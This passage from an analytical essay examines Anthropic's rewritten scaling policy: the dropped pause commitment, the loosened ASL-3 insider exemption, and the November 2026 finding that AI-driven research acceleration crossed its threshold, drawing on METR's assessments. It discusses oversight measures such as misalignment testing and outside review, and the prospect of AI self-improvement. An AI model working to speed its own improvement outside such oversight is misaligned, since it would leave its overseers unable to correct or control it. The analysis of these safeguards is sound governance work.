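Another reader challenged Karnofsky's claim that no government had come close to requiring a pause. A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice may proceed with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Taken literally, this requires the company to stop if it finds them unacceptable. The company proposes the criteria but has to defend them to regulators, whereas Anthropic could rewrite its policy with its own board's approval.

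GovAI's analysts at first reacted negatively to the new version, mainly because breaking a commitment to pause would have drawn public scrutiny, while Anthropic could acknowledge high risk in a Risk Report and justify going ahead with less alarm. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reports. After further study, they decided that being honest about constraints is better than making a promise nobody intends to keep, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

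GovAI still thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level. Neither would have required a scientific advance or help from competitors. GovAI also argued that if no company can act alone, Anthropic should have been lobbying harder for regulation.

### Why the commitment failed

Anthropic's explanation combines three problems: nobody had defined the safeguards, implementing them would have been extremely expensive, and competitors did not have to follow the same rules. These problems are hard to separate, but some can be tested against other cases.

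A commitment can work even if its safeguards are undefined. OpenAI had no written Critical standard for Astra and still stopped a lot of work, though the missing controls were quick to build.

With a complete list of ASL-4 safeguards, staff would have known what to build, but they still could not have built it in two years while training new models at full speed. Anthropic knew roughly what result it was aiming for, and RAND had described the security measures in detail. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to satisfy, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

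A required pause would have been a burden in any case, but competition made it intolerable. If every leading developer had faced the same pause, Anthropic would have lost time but not its position. Karnofsky allowed that slowing down might be right if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same. The two situations in which Anthropic still promises to delay fit this explanation, since in both it could stop without falling behind less careful rivals. They are weak evidence, though, because it is easy to make a promise that will probably never apply.

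So the direct cause was what Anthropic stood to lose by stopping alone. The missing definition made this worse by hiding the size of that loss. If Anthropic had tried to define ASL-4 in 2023, it would probably have learned early that it could not meet the standard without help, and it could have told governments while the danger was still years away. Because it left the level undefined, it did not learn this until its leaders thought they might need the safeguards within two years. In the lead-time example, Anthropic was in the 48-month case but did not know it until much of its warning time had passed.

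The success of ASL-3 shows that a company will build difficult safeguards when it knows what they are and can afford them. ASL-3 was better defined than ASL-4, but it was also cheaper, aimed at weaker attackers, and achievable by one company without stopping its other work. With one success and one failure at the same company, nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to the clearer definition.

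The ASL-3 standard was also less fixed than it seemed. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the standard's detailed list of measures with the results they had to achieve. On May 14, 2025, the same month it activated the safeguards, it widened the exemption for insider attacks from highly sophisticated insiders working for a state to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that a terrorist was more likely to use a jailbreak. Karnofsky says some staff had believed the standard covered attacks by technical employees with authorized access, but he thought protecting against them was unrealistic in the time available.

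Anthropic therefore also loosened a defined standard when part of it proved too hard. But outsiders could see exactly which protection it had removed and argue about the reason. For ASL-4, they had no list of protections to compare, and the company removed the entire obligation.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic rewrote its new AI research threshold twice in the first five months. In April it specified that reaching the threshold required AI capabilities as a whole to improve twice as fast, since doubling researchers' productivity might have a much smaller effect. It defines a doubled rate as two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at the doubled rate would bring an 81-fold gain.

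In July, Anthropic settled a harder case, in which progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, but AI help restored it to the old pace. AI would have doubled the speed of research, but the threshold would not be met, because progress would not be accelerating. Anthropic reasoned that this trend might continue unchanged, whereas the threshold was meant to detect the start of a runaway process. The distinction is defensible, but the company drew it only a week before July 15, the date of the models its August Risk Report covered.

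The July text gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second requires the company to "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it had seen before AI contributed much to the work. That doubling must be plausibly due in large part to automated research, and progress must be likely to speed up further.

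METR, which took no payment, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating this acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, some fifteen interviews, and access to internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. On Anthropic's own capability index, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from other developers lowered this estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

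These figures fall on both sides of the doubling in the policy, and METR's baseline period differs slightly from the policy's. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, still thought the threshold had "already been crossed". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, pointed out that the policy requires only that Anthropic observe or expect the doubling and that AI be a plausible cause.

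Outsiders can't easily check either reading. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on hidden material. But competition, which was largely why Anthropic had replaced the pause with transparency, was now also limiting how much it disclosed.

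On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered what Anthropic had written in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If so, Anthropic missed its own early warning by up to four months. The review also supports METR's complaint in May, when it warned that research could speed up substantially well before AI fully automated it.

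Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its statements to investors changed within days. It filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on November 2. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company said in this filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. In a second amendment the next day, the company said it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that the last two statements can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

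The crossing did not require Anthropic to pause. At this level, the policy has Anthropic carry out its security research projects, keep and analyze records of all critical development work, test its models systematically for misalignment, improve its search for jailbreaks, and publish the results in Risk Reports that at least one outside expert reviews. Most of these were already goals on the roadmap, and Anthropic had completed the jailbreak goal a month earlier.

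Even the duty to get an outside review is less certain than that list suggests. The detailed rules require it when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has said that its research as a whole crossed the threshold but that Mythos 5.2 did not. Read strictly, the rule may not apply until Anthropic names a particular model that has crossed it. Anthropic's promises to delay when it has a clear lead, or when competitors are safer, also apply only if it has such a model or is about to build one.

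Under the old policy, the finding would have obliged Anthropic to stop or to explain publicly why it would not, whereas now the company mainly had to continue with plans it already had. GovAI points out that the threshold in version 3.0 was the old working definition of AI R&D-5, and Karnofsky had said that crossing AI R&D-5 would require a pause or slowdown. The wording has changed since, so the two thresholds are not identical, and Anthropic might have used its escape clause.

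In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought a simple extrapolation from METR's findings meant AI might be less than a year from fully improving itself. The companies could still choose to stop, he noted, and Anthropic's policy leaves that choice to Anthropic.

The announcement lends some support to Karnofsky's argument about pressure. Less than nine months after removing the pause, Anthropic declared a major threshold crossed based on a forecast, before it was willing to say that any released model had crossed it. In the earlier arithmetic, F had become small, so the company could act on weaker evidence. But METR had published its estimate five days before, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose what it expects, so Anthropic might have made the same announcement with the pause still in force.
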